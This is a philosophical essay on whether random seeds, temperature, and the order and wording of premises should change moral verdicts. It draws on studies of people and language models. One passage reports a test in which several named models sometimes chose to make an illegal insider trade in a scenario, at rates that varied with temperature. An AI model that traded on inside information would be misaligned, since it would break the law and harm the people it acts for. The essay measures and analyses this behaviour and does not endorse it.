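The argument for requiring every run to reach the same outcome is that a different random seed, like a coin toss, gives no reason to change a verdict. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) contrasts moral judgments with tastes. Nobody objects if a diner orders pasta one day and pizza the next, but someone who calls capital punishment immoral on Monday and acceptable on Tuesday, having learned nothing in between, can be accused of inconsistency. As with the resident's two verdicts earlier, the change alone doesn't show which judgment to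 give up. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compare this to a disagreement between two equally competent people, except that here nobody can dismiss the other party as less competent, because both parties are the same person.

Two runs of one model on the same text fit this description even better than two days in one person's life, because both runs start with the same information and abilities.

It seems right to let a random number decide between two actions when the reasons for them balance exactly, as with the two identical tins, but this gives less support to letting *verdicts* vary. If closing the branch and keeping it open are equally good, the city may do either, so every run should answer "yes" to "May the city close the branch?" The coin belongs afterwards, when the council has to choose what to do. If 30 runs in 100 answer "no", those answers contradict the assumption that the two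 options are equally good.

A tie between the options better explains different outcomes when the question forces a choice, such as "Which should the city do?", because a run that rates the options equal still has to name one, and the seed may determine which. The experimenter can remove this constraint by allowing "either" as an answer. If the runs then converge on "either", the seed was breaking a tie, but if they still split between "close" and "keep", there was probably no tie.

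Another way to check for an exact balance is to improve one option slightly, which should tip the choice toward it. If the shelter turns out to have a slightly better roof and the split stays the same, the options were not exactly equal. We can't tell from the split alone whether the resident's values fail to rank the options precisely, as some philosophers think happens when we compare very different goods, or the shelter's quality has little effect on the model's answers. In the first case, chance might still have a role.

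Even when the options are truly tied, a random choice is harder to justify if many people depend on the same system. Suppose 100 cities with the same facts each consult the model once and follow its recommendation, and about 70 lose a library. Residents of those cities could ask why they fared worse than residents of the other 30, and the only true answer would be that the random numbers differed. A public lottery would be easier to justify because people would have known they were in one.

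### Setting the temperature to zero

Experimenters may set the temperature to zero to try to make every run agree. Libert and colleagues tested how temperature affects moral verdicts in the insider-trading scenario described earlier. They ran seven models at every temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with 300 samples at each setting, and counted how often the model made the illegal trade.

| Model | Rate of insider trading |
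|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B | About zero at every temperature |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 59 to 76 per cent throughout, falling slightly as the temperature rose |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.7 per cent at 0, about 30 per cent from 0.7 upwards |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3 per cent at 0, 53.3 per cent at 0.6, lower after that |

If temperature zero removed all randomness, a model would trade in all 300 runs or in none. DeepSeek traded in 16 of them (5.3 per cent), so the leftover variation from the server was enough to reverse a decision about a crime.

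The larger effect comes from the temperature itself. DeepSeek's rate rose tenfold, and its majority verdict went from a clear "no" to a narrow "yes". Unlike a new seed, a new temperature changes the distribution from which every seed draws. If the verdict depended on a single choice between two tokens, raising the temperature would move the less likely verdict steadily towards 50 per cent. DeepSeek's rate instead fell again after 0.6, which suggests that the temperature affected many small choices along the way, some of which led towards the trade and some away from it.

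A model's answer at temperature zero is a poor guide to what it "really" thinks, because it can differ from the answer the model gives in most runs at a higher temperature. Suppose that, at temperature 1, a model starts its deliberation about the library with the council's promise in 40 per cent of runs, with the cold weather in 30 per cent, and with the number of families in 30 per cent. Runs that start with the promise always end in "no", and the others always end in "yes", so the verdict rate for closing is 60 per cent. At temperature zero, the model always starts with the promise, because that is the most likely opening, and so it always says no.

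Temperature zero thus makes verdicts uniform much as reusing one seed would. The verdict no longer varies, but it still depends on something other than a reason. A model whose rate stays near zero or 100 per cent at every temperature, like the three that refused throughout, gives better evidence of a settled verdict, though those three may have learned to recognise the scenario.

### Asking the same people a week later

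Researchers can't change a person's random seed, but they can ask the same question again. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people from Britain and the United States six dilemmas in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated whether the agent should do it on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 labelled "Neither". Six to eight days later they rated the same dilemmas in the same order, and 241 of them rated them a third time after another six to eight days.

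| | First to second sitting | Second to third sitting |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between ratings | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Ratings that changed at all | 49 per cent | 43 per cent |
| Ratings that crossed the midpoint | 14 per cent | 12 per cent |

When participants reversed their judgement between the first two sittings, their rating moved by 3.56 points on average, so these were not small slips around the middle of the scale. The reversal rate ranged from 8 per cent for a dilemma about a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs to 20 per cent for one about a switch that sends poison gas towards one worker instead of five. Forty-six per cent of participants never reversed on any dilemma, and most of the rest reversed on only one or two.

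Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong then asked whether people had changed their minds for good reasons, which would be no cause for concern. They found evidence against this. Only about a fifth of the reversals came from people who said they had changed their minds after thinking or talking about a dilemma. Scores on a test of open-minded thinking did not predict who would reverse. The changes also tended not to last, and the odds of a reversal between the second and third sittings were about five times as high for people who had already reversed between the first two.

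That last result helps show how far a second sitting resembles a new seed. Suppose each person's verdict were a fresh draw at every sitting, with her own fixed probability of saying "do it". Among people whose second verdict differed from their first, the third would then differ from the second exactly half the time, whatever those probabilities were. If they had all changed their minds for good, it would almost never differ. Odds five times as high, with an overall reversal rate of 12 per cent, imply that very roughly a third of them reversed again, so people seem to behave partly as if they were drawing afresh each week.

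The resemblance is limited because a model begins each run with no trace of the last, whereas participants may remember their first answers and repeat them. The researchers changed the names in the dilemmas before the second sitting to make this less likely, but that also changed the wording slightly. During the week between sittings, nearly half the participants thought about the dilemmas or discussed them, and some may have been more tired or in a worse mood at one sitting than at the other. Memory should make human verdicts look steadier than fresh runs would, and the intervening week should make them look less steady. We don't know which effect is larger. The 14 per cent of reversals is close to the share of Luna's answers that changed, but the match is hard to interpret because the scales and questions differed.

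Researchers can't ask the same person for a verdict 300 times to measure how often she gives each answer. The human data give a flip rate for a population, which could come from everyone changing their verdicts occasionally or from a few people who find the case close changing theirs often.

### What averaging can and can't do

The obvious way to reduce the effect of chance with a model is to run it many times and take the majority verdict. If the model answers "yes" in 70 per cent of runs, a single run matches the majority 70 per cent of the time, the majority of 11 runs does so 92 per cent of the time, and the majority of 21 does so 97 per cent of the time. When the true rate is 55 per cent, it takes about 270 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the right majority, and at 51 per cent it takes nearly 7,000. When the split is that close, the rate is more useful to the council than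 the majority verdict.

Averaging over seeds works well because they are interchangeable, so nobody has to decide how much each one should count. Once the experimenter has set the temperature, the program determines how often each outcome comes up. But DeepSeek's majority verdict depended on which temperature the experimenter chose.

Of the other perturbation classes, changes of order come closest to allowing the same remedy as seeds, which is to average over a random sample. A list of *n* considerations can appear in *n*! orders, which is 24 for four considerations and more than 3.6 million for ten, so nobody can try them all for a long list. A few hundred orders drawn at random still estimate the average about as well as a few hundred seeds, because the error depends mainly on the size of the sample. They give much less assurance about the worst case. If one order in 10,000 produced a bizarre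 verdict, a sample of 300 would miss it 97 per cent of the time. It is also doubtful whether every order should count equally, since some place a reply before the point it answers.

There is no complete list of wordings to sample from. If a researcher asks a language model for 300 rewordings of the library question, the sample reflects how that model rewords things. Another model, or a local newspaper, would write a different set, perhaps with a different average. Researchers who report an average over wordings therefore have to say who or what wrote them.

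When a change alters the facts, the experimenter can sometimes use evidence to set the weights. If the council's count of forty families is uncertain, the experimenter can run the deliberation at several nearby numbers and weight each result by how likely that number is to be correct.

Personas are the hardest case, because weighting them is a moral decision. Suppose 95 per cent of runs with a utilitarian persona end in "close the branch", but only 20 per cent of runs with a defender of promises do. With equal weights the average is 57.5 per cent, and the branch closes. If defenders of promises count double, it is 45 per cent, and the branch stays open. More runs would make both figures more precise but would not help the council decide how much each view should count.

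## Should the order of considerations matter?

Changing the order, like changing the seed, adds no facts about the library or the families. But "order" can mean four things, and the case for ignoring it is much stronger for some of them than for others. An experimenter can reorder the *answers*, so that "keep it open" comes before "close it". She can reorder the *premises*, the facts and arguments that a deliberator reads about one case before giving a verdict. She can reorder the *cases*, so that a participant judges the library before or after a similar dilemma about a swimming pool. And some philosophers have imagined an ideal advisor who lives through several possible *lives*, necessarily in some order, before comparing them.

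### Answer options

Listing "close the branch" before or after "keep it open" doesn't change the question, the facts or the possible answers. No moral theory gives weight to an answer's position in a list, so the verdict rate should not depend on it. The effect of order is also easy to test, because two answers have only two orders and an experimenter can run both.

Suppose a model answers "close" in 80 of 100 runs when that option comes first and in 60 of 100 when it comes second. The average is 70, but the order changes the rate by 20 percentage points, and someone who had run only one order would not know it. If the figures were 55 and 45, the majority verdict would change with the order.

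In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023), Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reported that reordering the answers produced gaps in language models' accuracy of about 13 to 75 per cent, depending on the benchmark. They conjectured that position affects the choice when a model is unsure which of its top few answers is right. The models are several generations old and the questions had correct answers, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about moral verdicts today. The conjecture is more useful. It fits the experiment in which nudges to a committee's model changed the text only where two candidate words were almost tied, and it suggests that option order will distort verdicts most in cases as close as the library's.

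### Why the same premises should give the same verdict

The best argument for ignoring the order of premises comes from probability theory. On the standard account, a rational person who learns *E* should give any hypothesis *H* the probability she previously gave it on the supposition that *E* is true. This is updating by Bayes' rule. If she learns *E₁* and then *E₂*, she ends at

*P*(*H* | *E₁* and *E₂*) = *P*(*H* and *E₁* and *E₂*) / *P*(*E₁* and *E₂*),

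and she ends at the same number if she learns *E₂* first, because "*E₁* and *E₂*" is the same proposition as "*E₂* and *E₁*". Philosophers call this property *commutativity*. Gardiner, in *The Commutativity of Evidence*, states it as a general principle, that the order in which someone acquires evidence should not influence what it is reasonable to believe on the basis of that evidence.

Bayes' rule governs beliefs, such as whether the bus to the other library will keep running, not how much a promise counts against a family's need. But order needn't matter when weighing reasons either. If a resident gives each reason a weight and adds the weights, the sum is the same in any order. This is true even if the reasons interact, so that the promise counts for less once she knows the council made it only to win votes. As long as her verdict depends only on the set of things she has considered,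 their order can't affect it. If their order does affect it, she must be carrying something from step to step that depends on the sequence.

The simplest thing to carry from one consideration to the next is a running score. Suppose a resident starts at 50 on a scale where 100 means "certainly close the branch" and 0 means "certainly keep it", and after each consideration she moves halfway towards what it recommends. If she hears about the families first, she goes to 75, and the promise then takes her to 37.5, so she keeps the branch. If she hears about the promise first, she goes to 25 and then to 62.5, so she closes it. She follows the same rule and considers both reasons both times, but her decision changes because each step halves the influence of everything before it.

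In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg find the same fault in a common way of merging opinions, which is to average them. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 40 per cent likely to be true and then reads a columnist who puts it at 80. If she averages the two figures, she moves to 60. A second columnist who says 20 per cent brings her back to 40. If she had read the second columnist first, she would have gone to 30 and then to 55. Pettigrew and Weisberg recommend multiplying instead. The probabilities for the claim give 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and those against it give 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the claim gets 0.32 out of 0.44, or about 73 per cent. The second columnist then brings her back to exactly 40, and she ends there in either order. They argue that, given some neutral assumptions, no other formula has this property.

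Gardiner objects to the view that we should move towards any equally competent person who disagrees with us, because someone who does this with one person at a time can reach a different opinion depending on whom she meets first. Copies of a model that discuss a dilemma in turns face much the same problem. Multiplying the odds each copy gives would remove the effect of order, but it can still be a bad rule because it treats each opinion as independent evidence. Two copies that both say 80 per cent would move a listener from 50 to 94 per cent, although the second copy may only be repeating the first one's opinion.

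### When one premise undercuts another

Commutativity is harder to secure when evidence is uncertain, as it often is. Suppose the resident stands at a bus stop at dusk, trying to see whether the bus to the other library still runs, and a glimpse of a passing bus makes her 80 per cent sure that it does. For such cases the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule, *Jeffrey conditionalization*, that starts from the new probability *q* that the experience gives to *E*, here the claim that the bus still runs. Her new probability for any *H* is then *q* × *P*(*H* | *E*) + (1 − *q*) × *P*(*H* | not *E*).

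If the inputs are simply the numbers the glimpses leave her at, the rule is not commutative, because she always ends at the last input. She starts at 50 per cent, one glimpse takes her to 80, and a later one takes her to 30. If we swap the two numbers, she ends at 80 instead.

Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, questions whether the swapped inputs are the same evidence. In the first history, a glimpse moved her from 80 per cent to 30, which divides the odds by more than nine. In the swapped history, a glimpse moved her from 50 to 30, which divides the odds by a little over two. The two glimpses leave her at the same number, but the first is much stronger evidence. If we instead swap the factors by which the glimpses multiply or divide the odds, she ends at 30 in either order.

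That repair works only if a glimpse should carry the same factor whatever else the resident believes, and often it should not. Suppose she sees a photograph of the branch packed with children, which raises her confidence that it is busy on ordinary weekdays from 50 per cent to 90. Then she learns that the photograph was taken on the day of a puppet show. She ought to go back to about 50. But if all she kept from the photograph was "busy, 90 per cent", learning about the show will not lower her confidence, because a single puppet show is no evidence about other days. If she had known about the show beforehand, the photograph would hardly have moved her, so the same two premises leave her at 90 in one order and at about 50 in the other.

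In 2009 the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg turned this into a general problem in *Commutativity or Holism? A Dilemma for Conditionalizers*. He argued that neither Jeffrey's rule nor strict conditionalization, the older rule it generalizes, can satisfy both commutativity and *holism*, the view that what an experience supports always depends on background beliefs. Since both requirements seem plainly right, this looked like a serious defect in the rules.

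Critics have disagreed about how serious the problem is. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applied the rule to the wrong set of alternatives. In the library case, the resident should have updated on what the photograph showed, a full room on one particular day, rather than on her conclusion that the branch is busy. The news about the puppet show can then undo the photograph's effect, and both orders leave her at 50. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, also denies that there is a problem. Gallow accepts that there is one and attributes it to the rules not covering evidence whose meaning depends on a theory. He proposes a new rule that includes the ordinary one as a special case.

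An experimenter doesn't need to settle this dispute. On Wagner's account, the resident's mistake was to throw away the photograph and keep the conclusion. A deliberator who keeps all the premises and can reinterpret each in light of the others should not reach a conclusion that depends on their order. If the deliberator keeps only interim conclusions, order will affect the result even when every step was sensible. Human memory often works this way, and so does a language model that summarizes its earlier reasoning to save space.

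### How people and models handle a sequence

Most people handle sequences better than these examples might suggest. In Sarnoff's *The Structure of Sequential Updating* (2025), participants guessed which of two states was true from four coloured signals, each with a known probability of being correct (0.6 or 0.8 in the main versions), and stated their confidence after every signal. In some sequences three signals agreed and one conflicted, and Sarnoff varied the position of the conflicting signal. If the two states are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives 69 per cent confidence in the state favoured by three signals when the probability is 0.6, and 94 per cent when it is 0.8, wherever the conflicting signal falls.

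Most participants showed no order effect in almost all cases. Between a quarter and a third overreacted when the conflicting signal came last. Their confidence was then 25 to 57 percentage points lower than when the signal came earlier, and many switched to the state that the evidence as a whole counted against. If moral deliberation has a similar pattern, an average order effect would hide the difference between a large group who show none and a smaller group whose verdict the last speaker can reverse.

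Sarnoff also tested *prior sufficiency*, which studies of order usually leave out. By Bayes' rule, a person's current confidence should contain everything she needs from earlier signals, so she should respond to the next signal in the same way whether she built up 70 per cent confidence herself or the experimenter told her to start there. Prior sufficiency failed across the whole population. Among the people whom order did not affect, confidence was always more extreme when they had built it up signal by signal, by as much as 15 points. People also grew more confident as signals accumulated, even when the extra signals cancelled out. In a moral deliberation, pausing halfway and passing on only the interim verdict could therefore change the endpoint even for someone who ignores order. But Sarnoff's task has a correct answer and signals of known strength, unlike a deliberation about closing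 a library.

For language models, the clearest evidence also comes from problems with correct answers. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024), Chen, Chi and colleagues reported that shuffling the premises of a logic problem could lower a model's accuracy by over 30 per cent. Models did best when the premises appeared in the order in which a proof would use them. Models' reasoning has improved greatly since then, so the figure is out of date, but the pattern suggests a cause unrelated to values. A model may give a different verdict on the library because it fails to connect the bequest in line two with the building's floor plan in line nine.

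This also complicates averaging over random orders, because idealization is supposed to give a deliberator better conditions, and those include an order that helps it follow an argument. If under one order a model correctly concludes that the bequest applies, and under the 23 others it doesn't, the average mostly reflects the failures.

Order can carry information too. A smile followed by a frown means something different from a frown followed by a smile. Schwitzgebel discusses this example in a blog reply to critics of the research described below. If the description says that the council made its promise and then counted the families, a reader may infer that the need is new and that the council could not have foreseen it. Reversing the sentences may lead the reader to think the events happened in the opposite order. A reader may also assume that the writer put the most important point first.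 To avoid these inferences, an experimenter can date every event and state that the list is in random order, so that only the order of presentation changes.

### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

Order can matter more when people judge one case after another, because a verdict on one case can commit them to a verdict on the next. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this on professional philosophers, who should be the hardest to sway, and on two comparison groups. They gave participants pairs of moral dilemmas and varied which dilemma came first. Some pairs contrasted a harmful act with a harmful omission, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer one's own. Others concerned moral luck, such as two equally drunk drivers, only one of whom kills somebody.

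In the best-known pair of cases, a version of the trolley problem, a woman either diverts a runaway boxcar onto one person (Switch) or stops it by pushing a hiker into its path (Push). Among philosophers who saw a Push-type case first, 73 per cent rated the two actions as morally equivalent, compared with 54 per cent of those who saw a Switch-type case first.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman then asked about the *doctrine of the double effect*, on which it is worse to use someone's death as a means to save others than to cause it as a side effect. People often use this principle to explain why Push is worse than Switch. Among the philosophers, 46 per cent of those who had seen Push first supported it, compared with 62 per cent of those who had seen Switch first. They seemed to have adopted the principle that suited the verdicts they had just given. Results for the other principles were mixed. Case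 order affected philosophers' views on moral luck but not their views on acts and omissions, and the reverse was true for non-philosophers.

Critics could suspect that the philosophers had answered hastily or did not know the cases. The second study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), tested expertise under more favourable conditions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Nearly all the philosophers had doctorates, and 104 were professors who specialised in ethics.

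Each participant judged Switch and one other case, either Push or a version called Drop, in which the woman pulls a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path. They rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Half of them had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and imagine how they would respond to other versions of the case. Later in the questionnaire, everyone said whether they accepted the double-effect principle.

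| | Switch first | Push or Drop first |
|---|---|---|
| Average badness of Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Average badness of Push | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Average badness of Drop | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Rated Push and Switch equivalent | 24 per cent | 45 per cent |
| Rated Drop and Switch equivalent | 46 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Philosophers accepting double effect | 59 per cent | 62 per cent |
| Other academics accepting double effect | 51 per cent | 58 per cent |

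The ratings and equivalence figures cover philosophers and other academics together. Order affected the rating of Switch most. People who saw it first rated it mildly good, while those who had just condemned pushing or dropping someone rated it slightly bad. They seem to have held the earlier judgment fixed and adjusted the later one to fit it. Someone seeking reflective equilibrium makes the same kind of adjustment, and whatever she happens to judge first may have an unearned advantage.

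Participants in the reflection group spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, against 49 for other participants, and were less likely to rate the two actions equivalent (39 per cent against 54). But reflection did not detectably reduce the effect of order, and neither did a doctorate in philosophy, familiarity with the trolley problem, self-declared expertise, or a claim to have held a stable opinion beforehand. Among the ethics professors, 26 per cent rated the pair equivalent when Switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second, a larger shift than among other philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman advise caution about that comparison because it was one of many they made and the difference was not statistically significant.

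The study did not detect an advantage for philosophers, but it could easily have missed a modest one. One analysis showed a trend towards smaller order effects among philosophers than among other academics (p = 0.08). The separate figures for ethicists and other philosophers also imply a shift of roughly 14 points for philosophers as a whole, against 21 and 24 for all participants on the two pairs. If philosophers were immune to order effects, the study was large enough that it would almost certainly have shown it.

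Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested wording, using a puzzle by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. Programme A saves 200 for certain, and Programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Another version describes the same programmes by how many people will die. On the first such problem they saw, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the risky programme when the outcomes were described as deaths, compared with 32 per cent when they were described as people saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 per cent.

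Participants then saw a similar problem with the opposite wording, and their choices were closer to an even split. Schwitzgebel and Cushman use this result against the psychologist David Mandel's suggestion that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", a reading that could make both choices rational. If that were the whole explanation, the wording should have had the same effect when it came second. The shift towards the middle may even mean that people learned something from the change of description, though reading both versions did not cancel the effect of either.

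### Does a later verdict show bias or learning?

Many philosophers took such results to show that intuitions about cases are unreliable. They argued that a judgment is unreliable if the order of presentation influences it, and that order does influence judgments about thought experiments. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, object that the claim about unreliability is ambiguous. Researchers may measure a judgment while a participant is still going through the cases, or only after the participant has seen them all. Horne and Livengood call a difference in the first kind of measurement an *updating effect* and reserve the name *ordering effect* for a difference in the second.

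There is plenty of evidence for updating effects, but they need not be a fault, because a person can learn something from one case that bears on the next. There is much less evidence for ordering effects in Horne and Livengood's sense. They argue that if ordering effects were enough to discredit a way of judging, they would also discredit perception, memory, testimony and deliberate reasoning, since order influences all of these.

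Schwitzgebel answers that the size and frequency of the effects should worry us. In his studies with Cushman, order typically shifted opinion by 10 to 20 points, in every type of scenario they tried. He also doubts that a one-minute encounter with a trolley problem taught experts anything that would justify a new verdict. That seems right for someone who has taught the problem for years, but it is less convincing for the 23 per cent of philosophers in the second study who did not claim to know it.

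Whether judgments are measured midway or at the end matters more for idealization than Schwitzgebel's reply allows. An idealized verdict is supposed to be the one a person reaches after considering everything, but most of the figures in the table record what people said along the way. A participant who judged Switch harmless and then recoiled from Push had no chance to revise her first answer. As Schwitzgebel points out, the question about double effect came after both cases, so it measures an ordering effect even in Horne and Livengood's strict sense. But that is the result that did not replicate. In 2012, seeing Switch first raised philosophers' acceptance of the principle by 16 points. In 2015, acceptance was 3 points lower among those who saw Switch first, and the margin of error excluded a rise of more than 6 points.

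The failure doesn't show that the 2012 result was a fluke, because the later questionnaire used different cases and had half the participants do the reflection exercise. Only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to the original, too few to settle the question. Endorsements also still varied with the cases people had seen. Among philosophers who had judged Drop, 32 per cent said that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them impersonally, against 22 per cent of those who had judged Push. Still, there is strong evidence that the order of cases changes the verdicts people give as they go through them, but only weak evidence that it changes what they believe after seeing them all.

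In the same reply, Schwitzgebel discusses a different puzzle, raised by the philosopher Regina Rini. She asked why order would affect an ethicist who has defended a view on the trolley problem for years, since the ethicist should just remember that view, as Peter Singer would if asked about giving to the poor. Schwitzgebel's explanation is that many philosophers have no stable response to remember and don't know it, since order swayed those who claimed a stable opinion as much as the others. Rini replied in the comments that people may be reluctant to call their professional opinions unstable when a questionnaire unexpectedly asks. She would rather test philosophers who rely on a particular intuition in their published arguments.

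She also noted that the data don't show that most philosophers are susceptible. A shift of 21 points requires only about a fifth of people to answer differently. The shift can't come from people changing their minds at random from week to week, as some did in the experiment on repeated sittings, because random changes would be equally common in both groups and would cancel out.

### Lives in sequence

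Ideal advisor theories raise a problem about order that shuffling the considerations cannot remove. To say what would be good for someone, the advisor must know what her possible lives are like. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with choices between a religious and a secular life, or between the arts and business, and asks how we could compare the loves, pains and pleasures we would have as the different people we would become. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the approach is unworkable. As crazy88 and the co-author reconstruct it, his argument rests on the claims that some lives can be judged only by living them and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

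Together, these claims imply that the order matters. Suppose the resident's advisor has to know what it is like to spend a winter in a car with two small children and to grow up with a library branch as the only quiet room within reach. If she lives through the winter first, she may see the quiet room as a luxury, but if she grows up with the library first, she may feel its loss more sharply than the cold. She ends up with the same information either way, but no sequence is neutral.

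Loeb (1995) describes full-information theories as combining two intuitions, that what is good for a person must be linked to what motivates her, and that her fully informed motivations improve on her uninformed ones. But if two advisors have the same complete information and want different things, the difference between them can't be an improvement due to information.

Sobel considers whether amnesia could help. The advisor lives one life, forgets it, lives the next with a fresh mind, and gets all her memories back at the end. But suddenly remembering a life is not much like living it, and once she remembers everything, her outlook may differ so much from the one she had in each life that she misjudges them all. She might also go mad. Rosati has a related worry, which Norlin (1995) summarises in a review. To fully appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute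 obtuseness, an advisor would have to change character so completely that she had no personality of her own left with which to prefer one to the other.

Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that such a person is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He adds that the objection applies only to theories that require the advisor to know everything about her options. A theory that required her to know only what she is *capable* of knowing might avoid it. Defenders of such theories could respond similarly to Sobel's argument, since he thinks, in a passage Murphy (1999) quotes, that the limitations full information removes help shape our capacity to value things.

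Other replies reject one of Sobel's starting claims or his standard of success. In *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate on LessWrong, gwern reports that Anton Tupa denies that the advisor has to live a life, or adopt the viewpoint of the person living it, in order to judge it. Tupa thinks factual knowledge about the life would be enough. If he is right, the advisor can treat lives like any other premises, and the order in which she considers them should again make no difference to her verdict. Stephen Campbell would have the advisor compare lives in pairs and use a points system to settle ties and cycles, accepting a ranking that is only roughly accurate. gwern thinks the weakness in Sobel's argument is its assumption that the advisor must never be wrong. If we let her make mistakes, as we let every other judge, it is not a serious problem for her verdict to depend slightly on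 the order of her lives.

That last reply suits a procedure that only measures what a person values, such as the parliament of simulated selves that crazy88 and the co-author propose. Each member follows only one path, which avoids amnesia but means that no member has had all the experiences that Sobel thinks a comparison requires. Members may therefore overrate or underrate parts of their own lives. The choice of members also matters, because if most of the possible paths drive a person insane, picking members at random could produce what crazy88 and the co-author call "a vote by the mad".

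## Should the wording of the opening question matter?

When two wordings describe the same options with the same consequences, a deliberator should reach the same verdict under both. Decision theorists call this principle *description invariance*. Few people reject it, because a question's phrasing is not itself a reason to choose one option over another. People disagree much more about when two wordings describe the same options, since a new phrase can change what a reader infers, or even which question she answers.

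### The disease problem

The best-known violation is the disease problem. Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981) introduced it with a disease that threatened 600 people, and the philosophers in the order experiment judged a version with 800. In the original, one group of 152 read that Programme A would save 200 people, while Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under A, while under B there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

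Of the participants who read about people saved, 72 per cent chose the certain programme, compared with 22 per cent of those who read about deaths. The two versions describe the same outcomes, because if 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die. The risky programme saves 200 people on average, as many as the certain one, so the choice depends on a person's attitude to gambling with lives. Either caution or boldness may be reasonable, but a person should not be cautious when the outcomes are described as survivors and bold when the same outcomes are described as deaths. If the two groups were alike, the 50-point gap means that at least half of the participants would have chosen differently had they read the other version. The philosophers' choices differed almost as much between versions.

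### Does "200 will be saved" mean exactly 200?

Mandel suggests that readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. People often use numbers this way in everyday speech. Someone who says she has ten pounds on her is not lying if she has twelve.

On that reading, the two versions describe different programmes. When the text mentions survivors, A saves between 200 and 600 people, at least as many as B's average of 200. When it mentions deaths, A lets between 400 and 600 people die, at least as many as B's average of 400. Someone who only wants to save as many people as possible should choose A in the first case and B in the second, as most participants did.

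Schwitzgebel and Cushman have two objections. One, described earlier, is that the same wording had a weaker effect in the second problem that participants read. The other is that experts presumably know the numbers are meant to be exact, so Mandel's account predicts a smaller effect among them. Sixty-two per cent of the philosophers in their study said they were familiar with framing effects, but the wording affected them as much as the others.

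The objection about experts is stronger. Mandel could explain the weaker effect in the second problem by saying that participants who have just read about deaths and then read about survivors notice that the two numbers add up to the total, and start to read both as exact. He would find it harder to explain why people who already knew the puzzle were still swayed by the wording. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman allow that there may be other ways to interpret the choices as rational.

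A more direct test removes the ambiguity. Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, reported that the effect vanished when the text made clear that the numbers were exact. But Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016), in *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation*, taught participants the intended reading, checked with quizzes that they understood it, and still found strong framing effects. The "at least" reading may therefore explain part of the original result, but probably not all.

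An experimenter could also state in both versions that 200 people will live and the other 400 will die. The versions would then differ only in which number comes first, and the experiment would test order instead of wording.

Wordings that logically entail each other can still carry different information, because speakers don't choose their words at random. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, use the example of a glass that is both half empty and half full. People are more likely to call it half empty if it used to be full, so a listener can learn something about its past from the phrase. In the library case, "May the city stop funding the branch?" suggests that funding is normal, while "May the city go on funding the branch?" suggests that the spending needs a defence. An experimenter can reduce this effect by telling the deliberator that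 a coin toss decided the wording.

### From a comma to a different question

One way to check whether two wordings ask the same question is to see if someone could answer them differently without contradicting herself. If so, a changed verdict does not show that the deliberator made a mistake. The table applies this check to common rewordings, starting with the safest.

| Rewording | Example | Who could consistently answer differently? |
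|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | A colon replaces the question mark | Nobody |
| Synonyms | "Close the branch" becomes "shut the branch" | Nobody, unless a word has a second sense |
| Full paraphrase | The whole library story in new words | Someone who notices a hint that only one version contains |
| "May" and "must not" | "May the city close it?" becomes "Is it true that the city must not close it?" | Someone who thinks that no rule forbids the closure and no rule authorises it |
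| Yes/no reversal | "Do you approve of closing it?" becomes "Do you oppose closing it?" | Someone with no settled view |
| First to third person | "I am the mayor. May I close it?" becomes "May the mayor close it?" | Someone who fits her answer to the person asking |

A full paraphrase is riskier than a synonym because it involves many small choices of wording. If one version says that the council "promised" to keep the branch open and another says that it "said it would", a careful reader may think the second commitment is weaker. Experimenters can ask reviewers to compare the versions, but reviewers tend to look for changed facts and may miss a change in tone.

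"May" and "must not" are opposites in the usual logic of duty. But people also use "may" in a stronger sense, in which an act is permitted only if some rule or authority allows it. Someone who reads "may" this way and finds no rule either way will answer "no" to both questions in the table. An experimenter can avoid this problem by asking whether the city would do anything wrong by closing the branch. Replacing "may" with "should" would change the question, because a city may do many things that it has no particular reason to do.

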